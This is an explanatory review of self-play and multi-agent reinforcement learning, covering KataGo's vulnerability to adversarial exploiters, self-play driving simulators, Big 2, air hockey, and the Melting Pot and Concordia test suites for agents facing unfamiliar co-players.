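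Main agents play 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against past members of the league, chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and old main agents that the current agent can no longer beat. These games guard against forgetting, which can make training cycle through the same strategies.

The researchers compared versions of this scheme in smaller experiments, and the results depended on the measure. Plain self-play earned almost as high an Elo rating as a mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents, and a higher one than training only against past opponents. But its worst win rate against any past version of the agent was clearly the lowest. Adding the two kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents' ratings and made the league as a whole harder to exploit.

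The worst win rate against past versions measures forgetting, which is only part of the problem in Go. The nine-round defender could still beat every earlier exploiter, but it lost to a new one. To show that a league prevents such losses, researchers would have to freeze its final agent and train new exploiters against it, as Tseng and colleagues did with theirs. Success in StarCraft wouldn't show that a league could remove the ring weakness in Go, because the games differ in many ways.

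### Does an exploiter say anything about ordinary opponents?

One could object that these tests are unfair, because the exploiter played a vast number of games against a fixed program that could not adapt, and it could consult that program's network as it searched. Almost no real opponent has these advantages. Wang and colleagues note that many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and that as far as they knew nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Without further training, the exploiter also won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

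Averaging KataGo's win rate over all opponents would support the objection. Suppose KataGo won every game against ordinary players and 2.7% against the exploiter. It would still win about 99% of its games if one opponent in a hundred used the exploiter, but only about 51% if half of them did. By this measure, the exploiter matters only if it makes up a noticeable share of the test population.

The strongest reply is that people learned the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the exploiter's games and then used the strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else ran on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. He won again after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players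 later beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two more Go programs the same way.

The idea worked well against other programs because a person could adapt it to each one, though the exact moves carried over badly. It also worked without special access. The expert couldn't consult the programs' networks during play, and the exploiter had never trained against the other programs. Once the strategy was public, anyone with enough skill could use it, so the population of opponents could change. Diplomacy players changed in a similar way after playing the same agent many times.

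The objection still holds for agents that won't meet anyone with a reason to look for weaknesses, and partly holds for attacks that people haven't reproduced. Tseng and colleagues report that an expert reproduced several of their attacks by hand, including some on KataGo's defended networks and the transformer. They propose as a standard that a program should not lose in ways that a person of ordinary skill could have avoided by taking over for a few moves. None of their defended programs met this standard, since an amateur can almost always defend against these attacks.

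### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo is still training with computing power from volunteers. Its website announced a large new network in April 2026, and by July the project had collected more than 95 million training games. It has since released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the analysis is much stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply directly to these newer networks. Their own transformer had far less training, so it can't substitute for the new ones either.

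In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, losing the first game and winning the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the handicap was worth roughly 18 points and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move, enough to consider about 26,000 variations.

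Press accounts describe Shin's play as conventional. In the second game, he followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error and later split a large white group in the centre. In the third, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. He had prepared for one particular opponent by studying KataGo for months, but his preparation apparently did not include the ring attack.

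Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Self-play may be partly responsible. If a program chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as it would, it will tend to avoid risky moves that only a weaker player would get wrong. Such moves may be its best chance against a person with a head start. Shin's remark is only one player's impression from three games, and he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on the same terms.

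The two human results are hard to place on a single scale of playing strength. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win a close match with normal play, while a less famous expert using the ring attack beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones.

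## Driving, Big 2 and air hockey: where self-play held up

KataGo lost to opponents trained specifically to beat it. Most unfamiliar co-players don't set out to exploit the agent they face, and in several studies self-play agents performed with little or no drop when paired with them or playing against them.

### Five seeds in a new city

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers for cities from which they had no recordings of human driving. In their main experiment, they moved the drivers from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to Singapore, where it keeps left.

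A network first learned by behavioural cloning from 3,200 recorded Boston scenes. Copies of it then controlled every vehicle in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and approximate traffic density, and improved by self-play. A vehicle earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. If π⁰ is the Boston imitation policy and J(π) the expected reward, the new policy π maximises

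J(π) − λ E[ D(π⁰ ‖ π) ]

D is the divergence that Diplodocus used, but with the two policies in the opposite order, so the penalty is largest when π stops choosing actions that are likely under π⁰. The researchers set λ to 0.08 and called the method NOMAD.

They tested it on 800 recorded Singapore scenes of nine seconds each. Success is the share of vehicles that reach their goals in time. Realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well the policy's speeds, distances and road positions match those of human drivers. The Boston policy scored 42% on success and 0.68 on realism. Self-play raised success to 87–94% and realism to about 0.76–0.77, depending on the stage of training.

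The researchers paired five seeds in all 25 combinations to test whether each run had developed its own conventions. The ranges below cover the training stages with the best trade-offs between success and realism.

| Move | Success, same seed | Success, different seeds | Realism, same seed | Realism, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 87.3–94.3% | 87.2–94.3% | 0.758–0.771 | 0.758–0.771 |
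| Singapore to Boston | 72.4–88.5% | 72.1–88.2% | 0.729–0.740 | 0.727–0.739 |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 79.6–86.2% | 79.3–85.8% | 0.719–0.730 | 0.719–0.728 |

Changing the seed never lowered success by more than about half a percentage point at any stage. In laser tag, the same kind of swap lowered agents' scores by at least a third.

However, Wang and colleagues explain the agreement by noting that all five seeds started from the same imitation policy and were penalized for departing from it. Like Rainbow's agreement across seeds in Hanabi, the result shows that the method is consistent, but not that its drivers can share a road with another developer's. Drivers that learned by self-play from scratch reached 99% success, but their realism was only 0.65 to 0.70. Pairing those drivers across seeds would show how much the common starting point matters, but the published matrices cover only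 NOMAD.

The test also required little interaction. The median scene began with three vehicles, and typically only about half the vehicles in a scene were moving. Of the Boston policy's trips in Singapore, 57.7% failed, including 36.0% that failed after leaving the road and only 3.9% that failed with a collision. After self-play, 0.7% failed with a collision, so even if unfamiliar partners had doubled that figure, success would have dropped by less than one percentage point. The simulator lets vehicles drive on after a collision, so a trip with a crash can still count as a success, although the crash lowers its realism score.

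In another test, the other vehicles replayed recorded human trips. The self-play policies succeeded less often, but still much more often than the policies trained without self-play. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost conventions, since a driver that merges expecting others to make room fails when they don't. But the replayed vehicles can't react, whereas a person would usually brake, so this test may exaggerate the problem.

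### GIGAFLOW's randomised drivers

NOMAD's vehicles all had the same reward. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no human data but made the simulated traffic much more varied. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, produced 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world.

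Each road user chooses its action a with probability

π(a | W, S, A, C)

W is the fixed surroundings, S is the agent's own state, A is what it can see of the other agents, and C is a set of randomly drawn characteristics. C covers the vehicle's size and handling and the weight on each part of the reward, such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

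Road users know their own C but not anyone else's. A driver approaching a junction can't be sure the other car will stop, so it has to learn to handle both cases. A single network supplies the whole training population, and the distribution of C determines the share of each kind of driver.

The researchers tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier system on each, even though each of those systems was designed or trained specifically for its benchmark.

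| Benchmark | Other traffic | The researchers' account of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars that can change lanes, and staged events such as a pedestrian running into the road | Gridlock among the benchmark's own cars caused 33% of infractions, and pedestrians or cyclists darting out caused 20% |
| nuPlan | Cars that follow the lane centre and adjust their speed by formula | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, none of them blamed on the policy |
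| Waymax | Cars that follow recorded human paths and adjust their speed by formula | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, five of them avoidable |

The formula in nuPlan and Waymax is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard model of how a car follows the one ahead. In its basic form, a car's speed v changes at the rate

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

where v₀ is the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the gap the driver wants to keep, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes when the gap gets too small. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from real traffic, but their cars react according to this rule, so the results don't show how people would respond to the policy.

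Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents. Every road user in that test ran the same network, with settings that prioritized safety, so the figure is not evidence of transfer.

### A self-play driver without the randomisation

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler self-play driver, with one fixed reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. The tests used 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction and 1,000 random ones. A driver scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 possible trajectories and picks the best, can serve as a reference agent.

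| Driver | Scenes | Among self-play drivers | Among IDM cars | Among replayed human trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Interactive | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM | Interactive | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Self-play | Random | 64.0 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| PDM | Random | 66.8 | 63.7 | 56.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play driver overfitted to its training opponents, but the scores only weakly support this. In the interactive scenes, the driver loses 22% of its score among IDM cars and 35% among replayed trips. PDM, which didn't learn from any opponents, loses 17% and 29%. Most of the proportional drop therefore seems to come from harder traffic, and the self-play driver still scores nearly twice as much as PDM.

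The agent's collisions are better evidence of overfitting. In the interactive scenes, it caused almost none among agents like itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars and did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of self-play training.

The researchers think GIGAFLOW avoided this by randomising its rewards. They also trained a driver with randomised rewards, but used it mainly as test traffic and left it out of the main comparison, so that comparison doesn't show how randomised rewards affect transfer. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives a reason to doubt their explanation. Its drivers learned on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with randomised rewards modelled on GIGAFLOW's, but fell short of GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Loopholes in the reward and training on a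 single map may also have contributed.

*DriveZero* (2026) compares training in a mixture of recorded and IDM traffic with training that also includes up to ten vehicles driven by the learner's own policy. Adding self-play did no harm but brought no consistent benefit. Average scores over six tests were about the same, although the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

### Big 2: the current policy or saved copies

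Big 2 is a card game for four players, who each start with 13 cards and try to be the first to get rid of them. On each turn, a player passes or beats the last play with a higher card or combination. The winner gains a point for every card left in the other three hands, and the other players each lose a point for every card they still hold. These scores sum to zero, but the equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover games with four players.

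*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three sets of training opponents: the current policy in every seat, a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 saved checkpoints, and a hand-written program called Smart. Agents learned with either PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, or Monte Carlo Q, which estimates the value of each play from the final scores. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of a test program, so an agent as good as the test program would win 25% of them.

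| Algorithm | Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Saved checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Saved checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

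Training against the current policy gave the best results in every column, even against Smart, though with unlimited training an agent that faced only Smart should approach a best response to it. Patwa suggests that Smart, which never varies its play, kept leading games into the same few kinds of situation. He also thinks practice against old checkpoints was partly wasted on mistakes the learner could already exploit. Training took only 7 to 13 hours on a laptop, and he acknowledges that checkpoints may help in longer runs.

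A simpler possible explanation is that self-play gives the algorithm more experience per game. When the current policy fills all four seats, the algorithm learns from all four players' decisions. In the other set-ups it learns only from the learner's seats, so a game can yield as little as a quarter of the experience.

PPO's leads over checkpoint training are also small, at 1.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points. Each is 1 to 1.5 times the standard error expected from 1,000 games, and each result comes from a single seed. Monte Carlo Q has larger gaps in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. For comparison, a training bonus for less predictable play raised PPO's win rates by 4.7 to 6.6 points.

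Patwa takes the improvement against all three programs as a sign that the agents learned transferable strategies, but the programs are too similar to give that claim much support. Random picks any legal play, Greedy makes the weakest play it can, and Smart follows rules about saving high cards and keeping combinations together. They differ mainly in strength, and none learns or adapts. Any agent that learned to play competently would probably improve against all three. The results do show that self-play avoided a collapse like Rainbow's with simple rule-based partners. Patwa leaves cross-play between independently trained agents to future work.

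### Air hockey: one opponent or a pool of them

Teams in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023 programmed robot arms to play 15-minute matches, and the organisers supplied a baseline opponent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) trained one agent in simulation against only the baseline and another by self-play, with otherwise identical settings.

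| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-only agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-only agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The specialist beat the baseline by a much wider margin but lost heavily to the self-play agent. Neither agent had trained against the other.

Self-play was the broader form of training here because Orsula's learner faced a pool of opponents, which gave it far more variety than playing only its newest self would. Orsula first trained three agents with different rewards. Each lost 1 point for conceding a goal, but for scoring one the aggressive agent gained 1 point, the balanced agent 2/3 and the defensive agent nothing. A new agent then trained from scratch against a pool of 25 frozen opponents, made up of the baseline and eight saved copies of each of the first three agents.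 Its opponent was drawn at random each episode, and every 1,000 episodes a new copy of the learner replaced a random member of the pool.

The specialist's algorithm learns a model of the game and practises on imagined sequences of play, which may have added some variety to its training. Orsula had hoped that this might prepare it for new opponents, but the heavy defeat counts against that idea. However, the self-play agent's opponents were probably stronger as well as more varied, and the comparison covers only one agent of each kind.

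Which agent does better on average depends on the test population. Suppose a share q of opponents are self-play agents and the rest are the baseline. The specialist's average goal difference is then

14.4(1 − q) − 13.6q

and the self-play agent's is 5.9(1 − q), since it should break even with its own copies. The specialist comes out ahead as long as q is below about 38%.

### Why the scores held up

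Unfamiliar co-players lower an agent's score most when the right action depends on an arbitrary habit that they don't share. Players in Big 2 and air hockey have little reason to match one another's choices. The same explanation fits gathering and pathfinding, where swapping partners barely changed the score. Driving requires some coordination, for example when two cars reach a narrow gap together, but much of the time a driver only has to follow its lane and keep its distance. Among IDM cars, the self-play driver lost 8% of its score in the random scenes and 22% in the interactive ones. PDM's loss also rose, from 5% to 17%, so a change of traffic lowers scores more when cars interact heavily, even for a driver that has no training partners to overfit to.

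Driving has arbitrary conventions, but the rules settle some of them in advance. Keeping left or right is a coordination game like the choice between A and B in the first section. NOMAD's simulator starts each moving car in a lane, facing the direction of traffic, with its goal further along the road, so separate runs have no reason to choose different sides. The Boston policy had learned to keep right, which is the wrong side for Singapore, and in one scene two of its cars drifted to their right and met head-on. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, compared with 55.8% in Boston. The side of the road therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the cities.

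The main evidence for randomised co-players comes from GIGAFLOW and the air hockey pool. The air hockey comparison changed only the training opponents, but it doesn't show whether their variety or their strength made the difference. GIGAFLOW also trained on far more driving than the plain self-play driver, so randomisation may not explain the whole difference between those two. In Big 2, adding old checkpoints didn't help, which seems to be evidence against variety. But an old checkpoint is mostly a weaker player with the same aim, whereas GIGAFLOW's drivers and the air hockey agents had varied aims. That kind of variety may prepare agents better for unfamiliar players.

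Easy tests could also hide failures. PDM scores 92 out of 100 on nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 scenes, apparently the same set on which GIGAFLOW had 15 collisions. But the plain self-play driver scored only 67 there, mainly because it drove uncomfortably and left small safety margins, so easy traffic alone can't explain GIGAFLOW's high score. Still, the traffic was not adversarial, and none of these studies reports training an exploiter against its finished agent.

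## Melting Pot and Concordia: tests built from unfamiliar populations

Many of the tests so far used whatever unfamiliar players were available, such as agents trained from other random seeds, a few hand-written programs or recorded human trips. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, instead supplies more than 80 tests with co-players built for testing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite to compare learning algorithms by how well their agents do with players they have never met.

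### The protocol

The suite has 21 games, called substrates, for two to sixteen players. They include versions of rock-paper-scissors, capture the flag, Overcooked and several social dilemmas. Researchers may train agents in a substrate by any method and for as long as they like. In the test, the agents no longer learn, and they play the same game with unfamiliar background agents filling some of the places. A substrate combined with a background population is called a scenario.

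In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority, and in visitor mode they are in the minority, like the lone DORA among six SearchBots in Diplomacy. Some scenarios split the places evenly. Resident mode tests whether a group's habits survive when a few strangers join. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can recognise an established group's habits and fit in. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, a share that may change from day to day.

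If m of the players are tested agents, the score is their average expected return, and the background agents' returns don't count:

S = (1/m) Σ_i E[R_i], summed over the tested agents

The test fills each tested place with a policy drawn from the trained group, independently of the other places. The group therefore can't rely on a fixed division of labour, because the agent that learned one of the jobs may not be drawn.

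### A prisoner's dilemma in both modes

In one substrate, eight players walk around a map and collect cooperation and defection tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each player's move mixes cooperation and defection in proportion to the tokens it holds. A player with three cooperation tokens and one defection token earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 against a pure cooperator, which earns 2.25. The player with the lower payoff then leaves the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps. After a tie, the player hit by the beam leaves.

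Two of the scenarios use background agents that nearly always cooperate. In one, a single tested agent visits seven background agents. In the other, two background agents join six tested residents.

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. A3C is a well-established general method, V-MPO was then among the best for single-agent tasks, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. They also trained a prosocial version of each, in which the players shared their rewards during training. The reference agent in the table is an A3C agent trained directly in the scenario to maximize only its own reward.

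| Agent | With its training partners | Resident, joined by two cooperators | Visitor among seven cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 7.1 | 10.7 | 30.9 |
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| OPRE | 7.1 | 10.8 | 28.2 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| V-MPO | 7.3 | 10.8 | 21.3 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| Reference agent | – | 11.5 | 55.7 |
| Random | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

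With their training partners, the prosocial agents earn roughly three times as much as the selfish ones. They keep a smaller lead as residents, but as visitors they earn far less than the selfish agents, which have seven cooperators to exploit. When two defectors join the residents instead, the selfish agents earn slightly more as residents too, with 7.0 to 7.4 points against 6.2 to 6.6.

Again, a higher score doesn't mean a smaller shortfall. Plain A3C earns more than four times as much among the seven cooperators as it did in training, but still falls 24.8 points short of the reference agent.

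The prosocial agents' low scores among cooperators are harder to explain, since almost nobody there defects against them. The rule for ties may be one reason. Two cooperators always tie, and the one that fires first stays in the game while the other leaves. When agents are trained on shared rewards, their reward depends less on which of the two leaves, so they may have learned to let others fire first. The published scores can't confirm this.

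### How the researchers made the background agents

Writing 80 test populations by hand would take a great deal of work, so the researchers trained most of the behaviour instead. They did this in three steps:

1. **Specification.** The designer decides how a background agent should behave and chooses rewards that encourage it, such as a reward for collecting defection tokens. For more complex behaviour, a network learns several simple skills, and a short program switches between them. In Clean Up, where players must clean a river for apples to grow, one such agent cleans only while others are cleaning.
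2. **Training.** The background agents train with a variety of others, including some likely to resemble the agents that researchers will later test. Otherwise they might break down when they meet those agents.
3. **Quality control.** Each candidate plays 10 to 30 games with other fixed agents, and the designers reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

The method can test abilities that no trained agent yet has. In one apple-picking game, each room has two entrances, so two players must trust each other to guard one each and not take too many apples. The researchers could not train agents to trust one another in general, so they penalised background agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each of these agents then stays on its own side, guards its entrance and picks apples sparingly, which makes it a good partner for any agent that can cooperate.

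### Where training scores misled

Returns vary widely between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled them. If R is an agent's return in a scenario, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns of any agent there, its score is

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Among the seven cooperators, for example, plain A3C scores (30.9 − 1.9) / (55.7 − 1.9) = 0.54 and prosocial A3C scores 0.07. The best agent always gets 1, and it is often but not always the reference agent. Selfish reference agents did badly in some games that require cooperation. In others, their opponents were too strong for them to learn much, whereas self-play agents started against opponents as weak as themselves.

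Rescaling matters most when the background agents complete the task themselves. In a version of Overcooked with four cooks, an agent that acted at random scored 198.6 when it joined three competent background cooks, which was higher than the scores of four of the six trained agents. None of the trained agents learned to deliver a soup when they played among themselves.

V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did better than the other two in competitive ones. Training scores couldn't have shown this lead, because in a zero-sum game the average return among agents that trained together is always zero. In King of the Hill, where two teams fight over a central area, all three algorithms scored 0 in training. Against one unfamiliar team, V-MPO scored 628, OPRE −942 and A3C −895.

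In other games, the agents that scored higher in training scored lower with unfamiliar players. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, a player who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Prosocial OPRE averaged 41.6 with its training partners, and plain OPRE averaged 29.5. As a visitor among hare hunters, the prosocial version scored 2.4 and the plain one 26.4. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate, which lets defectors exploit them. That can't be the whole explanation, because prosocial OPRE also scored lower among stag hunters, with 16.4 against plain OPRE's 34.1.

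Prosocial training is not always worse. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random when playing with each other. The researchers conclude that a good agent would have to adjust how selfish it is depending on the other players.

Another test, universalisation, fills every player slot with copies of one policy. In a chemistry game with two food cycles to maintain, OPRE averaged 237.9 with its training partners and at least 138.6 in each scenario with background agents, but only 1.5 with copies of a single policy. Its agents had specialised, so a group of identical agents left part of the work undone.

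### Do the designers decide the ranking?

A test suite measures how well agents do with the co-players its designers chose. If the designers had included more defectors, agents wary of strangers would have ranked higher, just as tit-for-tat can lose first place in a tournament with a different mix of entrants.

The prisoner's dilemma scenarios show how much this can matter. On the rescaled scores, prosocial A3C scores 0.25 higher than plain A3C as a resident with two cooperators and 0.47 lower as a visitor among seven. If these two scenarios were the whole test, the plain agent would rank higher with equal weights, and the prosocial agent would rank higher only if the resident scenario made up more than about 65% of the score.

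Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes, and they describe their evaluation as a simple one. They argue that the suite can grow to address its limited coverage, because anyone can train new background agents and add scenarios, and better learning algorithms will produce more capable background agents.

Adding scenarios can fill gaps in the suite, but it doesn't determine how much each scenario should count. Leibo and colleagues published a separate score for each scenario, so readers can reweight them, as they can the pairing scores from Axelrod's first tournament. Reweighting can't account for kinds of co-player that the suite leaves out. Many of the background agents learned with A3C or V-MPO, two of the algorithms under test, so they may resemble the tested agents more than people or rule-based programs would.

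### When the mix changes after training

Some Melting Pot games have several scenarios that differ mainly in how many unfamiliar background agents are present. In Commons Harvest, 16 players pick apples, and an apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch picked bare never recovers. In the open version, anyone can reach every patch. In the closed version, the apples are in rooms that a single player can defend with its beam. The table shows the average return of the tested V-MPO agents as background agents take more of the 16 places.

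| Background agents | Open, selfish | Open, prosocial | Closed, selfish | Closed, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3 | 65.7 | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 96.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 91.4 | 16.3 |
| 12 | – | – | 81.2 | 4.7 |

In the open version, the prosocial agents have learned restraint, which yields a very high return as long as everyone shows it. Two greedy strangers are enough to cut their return by more than 60%, and with six, the selfish agents outperform them. The selfish agents' return barely falls because they were already stripping the patches themselves.

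In the closed version, the selfish agents lose only 18% even when strangers hold three quarters of the places. An agent that guards its own room depends little on what the others do. (The strangers in the closed version also harvest with more restraint when they control a room, so the two versions are not exactly comparable.)

### The Concordia contest

Concordia applies the same protocol to agents built on language models. It is a simulator in which agents describe their actions in ordinary text and a program called the game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held in late 2024, which had 197 participants and in which 25 teams submitted final agents.

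Every agent ran on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. The teams supplied only the code around the model, which handled tasks such as memory, prompts and calculations.

The contest had five substrates:

- In the pub game, friends with different preferences try to end up in the same place, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
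- In the labour game, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, and each can earn more in the short term by working while others strike.
- In state formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own people satisfied.
- The reality show is a series of social dilemmas, with time to talk before each one.

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and new background agents, in both resident and visitor modes. Some background agents helped everyone, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only with those who cooperated. The organisers also included a few populations that offered little chance to cooperate, to see whether the agents would notice.

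The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the theoretical minimum and maximum for each scenario. Unlike Melting Pot's scores, this figure doesn't depend on which other agents took part. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent", a simple baseline that the organisers supplied.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it should require. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Because there were only 14 scenarios and most had several labels, it is hard to be sure which required ability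 accounted for the lower scores.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. But participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which could explain some of the drop. The results are also weak evidence about newer language models, since they come from one small model that sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer.

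The contest ended with a second change of co-players. The top five agents and the baseline played one another, and the organisers calculated new Elo ratings.

| Agent | Elo in the held-out scenarios | Elo among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| CGCal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational-agent baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

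The ratings in the two columns come from different groups of players, so only the order is comparable. Megamind fell from first to last, and CGCal rose from fourth to first. The top five had been within 26 points of one another, so chance could easily reorder them. Megamind's fall below the baseline is more surprising, but it depends on the rating method. Smith and colleagues also tried three voting methods, which all placed CGCal first, Megamind fourth and the baseline last. CGCal's designer had told it to look for common ground with the other agents while keeping its own profit in mind, whereas Megamind chose among several personalities to counter whoever it was facing.

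### More variety in training

Training agents in more varied populations should help them when they meet unfamiliar ones. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) tested this in four games. They trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents, and of sixteen in Capture the Flag, then had agents from different populations play together.

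To check that larger populations really were more varied, they showed pairs of agents the same situations and compared their action probabilities. The distance between two policies π and π′ in state s is

½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

The distance between two agents is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If one turns left 90% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, and both otherwise turn right, the distance is 0.5.

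Average distance rose with population size in all four games, but scores did not.

| Game | Players | Effect of a larger training population on scores |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch, a shared orchard | 6 | None detected |
| Traffic Navigation, crossing a grid without collisions | 8 | None detected |
| Overcooked | 2 | Higher, mostly from one agent to two |
| Capture the Flag | 4 | Elo of 751, 936, 1042, 1123 and 1145 for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents |

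In Capture the Flag, the rating gap implies that agents from the largest population should beat agents from the smallest in about 91% of matches. Doubling the population from eight to sixteen added only 22 rating points, enough to raise the chance of winning from 50% to 53%.

McKee and colleagues point out that different actions can have the same outcome, so a population can look varied without posing different problems. This might explain why two of the games showed no effect. All the test partners also came from the same training method, so the study can't show whether larger populations prepare agents for people or for programs of another kind.

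The researchers also varied the number of training maps from 1 to 10,000. Agents trained on about 1,000 maps did nearly as well on new maps as on familiar ones. In HarvestPatch, however, the highest scores went to agents trained on one map that joined a group trained on 10,000, and the lowest went to agents trained on 10,000 maps that joined a group trained on one. A newcomer's score evidently depended heavily on what the group had learned, perhaps because a well-trained group leaves more apples for others.

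A method from Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, deliberately creates co-players unlike any that training has produced. In each training game, randomly chosen places go to stand-ins with their own networks. If π_i is learner i's policy and φ_i its stand-in's, the average divergence between them is

L = (1/N) Σ_i E[ D(π_i ‖ φ_i) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and N the number of learners. For a while, the stand-ins adjust to make L smaller, so they become slightly outdated copies of the learners. This gives much the same practice as playing saved past versions, without the need to store them. The stand-ins then adjust to make L larger, which pushes them away from whatever the learners usually do. The two phases alternate throughout training.

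Feng and colleagues tested six methods on 25 scenarios from five Melting Pot games, and theirs did best in 22. The scores are rescaled among those six methods, so a score of 1 means only that a method was the best of the six, and it may still be far from good play. They also removed parts of their method in a game where players earn points only when they collect the same colour. Scores dropped sharply without the phase that pushes stand-ins away, which makes sense because learners that always agree on a colour get no practice with anyone who prefers another. Feng and colleagues say that both phases are necessary, but they didn't test the pushing phase alone.

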